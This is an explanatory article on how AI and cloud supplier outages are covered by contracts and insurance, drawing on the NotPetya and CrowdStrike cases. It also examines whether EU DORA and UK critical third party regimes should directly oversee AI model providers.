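Over a 30-day month, a 99.9% uptime target permits about 43 minutes of downtime, and a 99.5% target permits 3.6 hours. Claude's outage on 3 September 2026 lasted just under three hours, so it could have fallen within a 99.5% monthly target. Credits are small compared with the harm an outage can do. A company that spends $20,000 a month on a model would get $2,000 from a 10% credit, even if it had lost a day's sales.

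None of these uptime promises covers wrong answers, because a service that responds with a mistake still counts as available. OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend business customers against some copyright claims over their models' output. AI providers will therefore accept some liability when customers demand it, but they have been much less willing to compensate them for lost business.

### Why insurers fear one large event

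Insurance can cover some of the loss that a vendor's contract leaves with the customer, but it works best when customers' losses are independent. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. It expects to pay $100 million a year and charges $120 million in premiums. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed premiums in only about one year in forty.

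If half of those customers relied on one vendor, and its failure cost each of them $1 million, the insurer would owe $5 billion at once, almost 42 years of premiums. Insurers therefore limit what they pay on each policy and buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Reinsurers face the same difficulty, since a worldwide failure can produce claims from many insurers on the same day.

Many cyber policies have a waiting period, commonly 8 to 12 hours, before they pay for lost business. Some cover interruptions caused by attacks but not those caused by a vendor's mistake, and some pay less when the failure is at a supplier.

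### Whether NotPetya was an act of war

Merck and Mondelez claimed for their losses from NotPetya under property insurance that covered damage to data and software as well as buildings. Their insurers refused to pay in full because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The attribution of the attack to Russian military intelligence therefore supported the insurers' argument, although neither company had any part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine.

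Merck sought about $1.4 billion from its insurers for losses from NotPetya. A New Jersey court ruled for the company in a decision published in January 2022, finding that the policies' war exclusion applied only to traditional warfare. The judge noted that insurers had known for years that states carried out cyberattacks but had not changed their wording to exclude them. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. It held that the exclusion did not apply to an attack on an accounting software company and its non-military customers, so it did not need to decide whether Russia was responsible. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, shortly before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

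Mondelez sued Zurich, its insurer, in Illinois in 2018 over a claim of more than $100 million. The companies settled during the trial in 2022, without a ruling on the exclusion. Neither settlement's terms are public. Policyholders can cite the New Jersey rulings, but courts in other states and countries do not have to follow them.

Insurers have since rewritten their exclusions. In August 2022 Lloyd's of London, an insurance market, told its members to exclude certain state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. The exclusion had to cover attacks that significantly impair a country's security or its ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the parties would decide which state was responsible.

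Another attack like NotPetya might still lead to insurance disputes. If an attack impairs a country, one of the model clauses that London insurers drafted still covers computers elsewhere. Under that clause, an insurer might refuse to pay for machines in Ukraine but have to pay for machines in New Jersey infected by the same malware. Other versions are stricter, so two victims with seemingly similar policies could get different results.

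### What insurers paid for CrowdStrike and how they treat AI

Insurance covered little of the loss from the CrowdStrike outage, even though the outage was clearly not an act of war. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover 10% to 20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion. CyberCube estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion, and Guy Carpenter at $300 million to $1 billion. Large companies had agreed to bear the first part of any loss, and many customers recovered before the waiting periods in their policies ended.

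Whether a policy covers a loss can also depend on a few words. Southwest Airlines had a policy that paid for costs it would not have incurred "but for" an interruption. In a January 2026 ruling about an earlier failure at the airline, a Texas federal court read this phrase broadly, in Southwest's favour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas federal court hands cyber policyholders major win* (2026). Delta's losses were mostly payments to passengers, so airlines have a clear interest in broad readings. Insurers could respond by raising prices or narrowing the wording.

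AI outages have mostly been too short for this kind of cover. A policy with an eight-hour waiting period would have paid nothing for the failures of 3 September 2026. Wrong answers from an AI may also harm the customer's own clients, who then sue. Those claims fall under liability insurance, and some insurers have begun to withdraw cover for them. In January 2026 Verisk, which also drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

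Other insurers are willing to cover AI losses. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through insurers at Lloyd's for losses caused by AI tools that perform badly. An insurer can price such cover if it tests the tool and customers' failures are independent of each other. Pricing is harder if thousands of policyholders use one model and receive the same bad change on the same day. Insurers could require customers to have a tested backup, as many already require basic security measures, but a backup would help only with outages.

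### Financial regulators on AI suppliers

Regulators have approached the problem mainly through banks and insurers, whose failure can spread to the rest of the economy. The Bank of England's financial stability committee has monitored banks' dependence on cloud companies since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that reliance on a few suppliers could increase the risk to financial stability unless regulators oversaw those suppliers more directly, according to HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024).

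The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20, extended this warning to AI in November 2024. It listed dependence on a few suppliers among AI's main risks to the financial system, along with the chance that firms using similar models would make similar trades. The Bank of England raised both concerns in April 2025, warning that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risk at the same time.

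A survey published in 2024 by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the supply of AI models to financial firms was less concentrated than the supply of cloud services. The three most common model suppliers made up 44% of all those that firms named, compared with 73% for the three most common cloud suppliers. But these shares do not show whether two suppliers use the same data centre, or whether a firm could continue without either.

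The first annual report under the EU's new rules attributed a third of technology failures in the financial sector to outside suppliers, according to Walker (2026), in *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*. EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro area banks to suppliers, and found that malicious acts caused relatively few of the major incidents. The two shares count different things, but both suggest that a supplier's mistake can harm a bank even if the bank's own defences are good.

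### Direct oversight in the EU and the UK

The EU and the UK now let regulators oversee some suppliers directly as critical third parties. The EU does this through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| **Who designates** | The three European authorities for banking, insurance and markets | The Treasury, usually on regulators' advice |
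| **Test** | Effect of a failure, importance of the firms affected, use in critical functions, and difficulty of replacement | Failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it |
| **Main powers** | Demand information, inspect, recommend changes and fine providers that do not cooperate | Demand information, assess resilience, and make and enforce rules |
| **Designated by early December 2026** | 19 providers | 9 providers |
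| **Specialist AI developers** | None | None |

The European authorities used the registers that financial firms must keep of their technology contracts to assess suppliers, then gave those they considered critical a chance to respond, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 providers, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses. Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) also lists IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group.

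Two parts of the EU test matter especially for AI. Under the legal text in Advisera's *Article 31*, regulators must count indirect reliance through subcontractors, so a bank that uses Claude inside another company's product still adds to Anthropic's importance. They must also consider how hard the supplier is to replace. For many uses, customers could switch AI models within weeks, but a bank whose only model stopped would have none until it had switched.

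The same difficulty may explain why CrowdStrike is on neither the EU nor the UK list of critical providers, even though its 2024 outage cost the Fortune 500's banks an estimated $1.15 billion. Banks can choose among several security products, so each vendor looks replaceable, but a faulty update leaves them no time to switch. The authorities have not published their reasons for leaving out particular companies.

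Under DORA, regulators can fine a provider that refuses to give information, allow an inspection or report on what it has done, but only after at least 30 days, according to the copy of the law published by Springlex (2022). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022) caps the fine at 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for each day, for up to six months, or about 0.5% of a year's turnover in total. A provider that rejects a recommendation does not face this fine, but regulators can publicise its refusal and, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it. Such an order could cause some of the disruption that oversight is meant to prevent.

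British regulators can write binding rules for the suppliers they oversee. Those suppliers must manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators and customers informed during major incidents (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). They must also assess themselves every year (Linklaters, *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*, 2026). The Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle businesses as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

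### Whether AI providers are next

Google provides AI as well as cloud services, so one leading AI provider is already partly under oversight in both places. How far this extends to Gemini is unclear. According to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, UK oversight covers only the systemic services a company supplies to finance. Regulators can also examine the Amazon and Microsoft clouds through which banks use other companies' models. This may let them assess whether the data centres are reliable, but probably not how Anthropic or OpenAI tests changes to its models.

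At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, European officials indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the test in future. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining but that there was no timetable. A company can apply for designation itself, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

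The UK House of Commons Treasury Committee called in January 2026 for the government to designate major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). By early December, the Treasury had designated only the cloud providers.

The EU's AI Act does not fill the gap. It requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce "systemic risk", protect the models from attack and report serious incidents. But it presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, which reflects the model's size and amount of training more than how many organisations depend on it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that this criterion is too narrow, because a less advanced model can also do widespread harm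 if enough institutions adopt it.

The AI Act also sets no uptime requirement for these models. Its definition of a serious incident includes a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, which a three-hour outage would rarely cause. The Act deals mainly with what a model might do, and DORA with whether a financial firm can keep working when a supplier fails.

### The case for oversight and its limits

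The clearest benefit of oversight could be that regulators can obtain information that customers cannot. After the failures of 3 September 2026, outsiders could only infer that Claude and Grok had shared a fault in Memphis. A regulator could have required Anthropic to say which data centres it used and which models depended on them. With answers from several providers, the regulator could tell banks which models would be poor backups for each other. Individual banks have little reason to pay for this research, since most of the benefit would go to others.

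Critics worry that oversight will strengthen the companies it covers. Simmons & Simmons' *DORA* says that volunteering for designation can give providers "a competitive edge" because it shows that they accept scrutiny. A cautious bank might then prefer a designated provider to a smaller one, which would increase the concentration that worried regulators. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports a related warning that regulators depend on large technology companies' expertise and may give them influence over how the EU's AI rules work. Regulators could make banks less likely to favour designated providers by stating plainly that designation is not a mark of quality. The FCA already says that designation is not the same as authorisation.

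The cost is easier to defend. Designated providers in the EU pay for their own oversight, and A&L Goodbody's *DORA* notes that the European Commission has drafted separate rules for the fees. Providers will probably pass some of these fees on to customers. But both regimes cover only a few very large suppliers, so small AI companies should not have to pay for inspections.

EU regulators' limited reach abroad is a more serious problem, since the leading AI providers in Europe are mostly American. Once the EU designates a foreign provider as critical, financial firms may keep using it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. Regulators can then question and fine the subsidiary, but the engineers and computers may still be in California or Tennessee. EU inspectors can visit sites abroad only if the provider consents and the foreign government does not object. Clancy and Pielichata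 (2026) report in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that control over cloud companies could be limited for this sort of reason. EU and British regulators signed an agreement in January 2026 that helps them share information, but it does not bind the United States.

The EU and UK regimes also cover only services to the financial sector. Hospitals and airlines suffered some of the worst disruption in July 2024, but neither regime gives them a regulator that can question an AI provider on their behalf.
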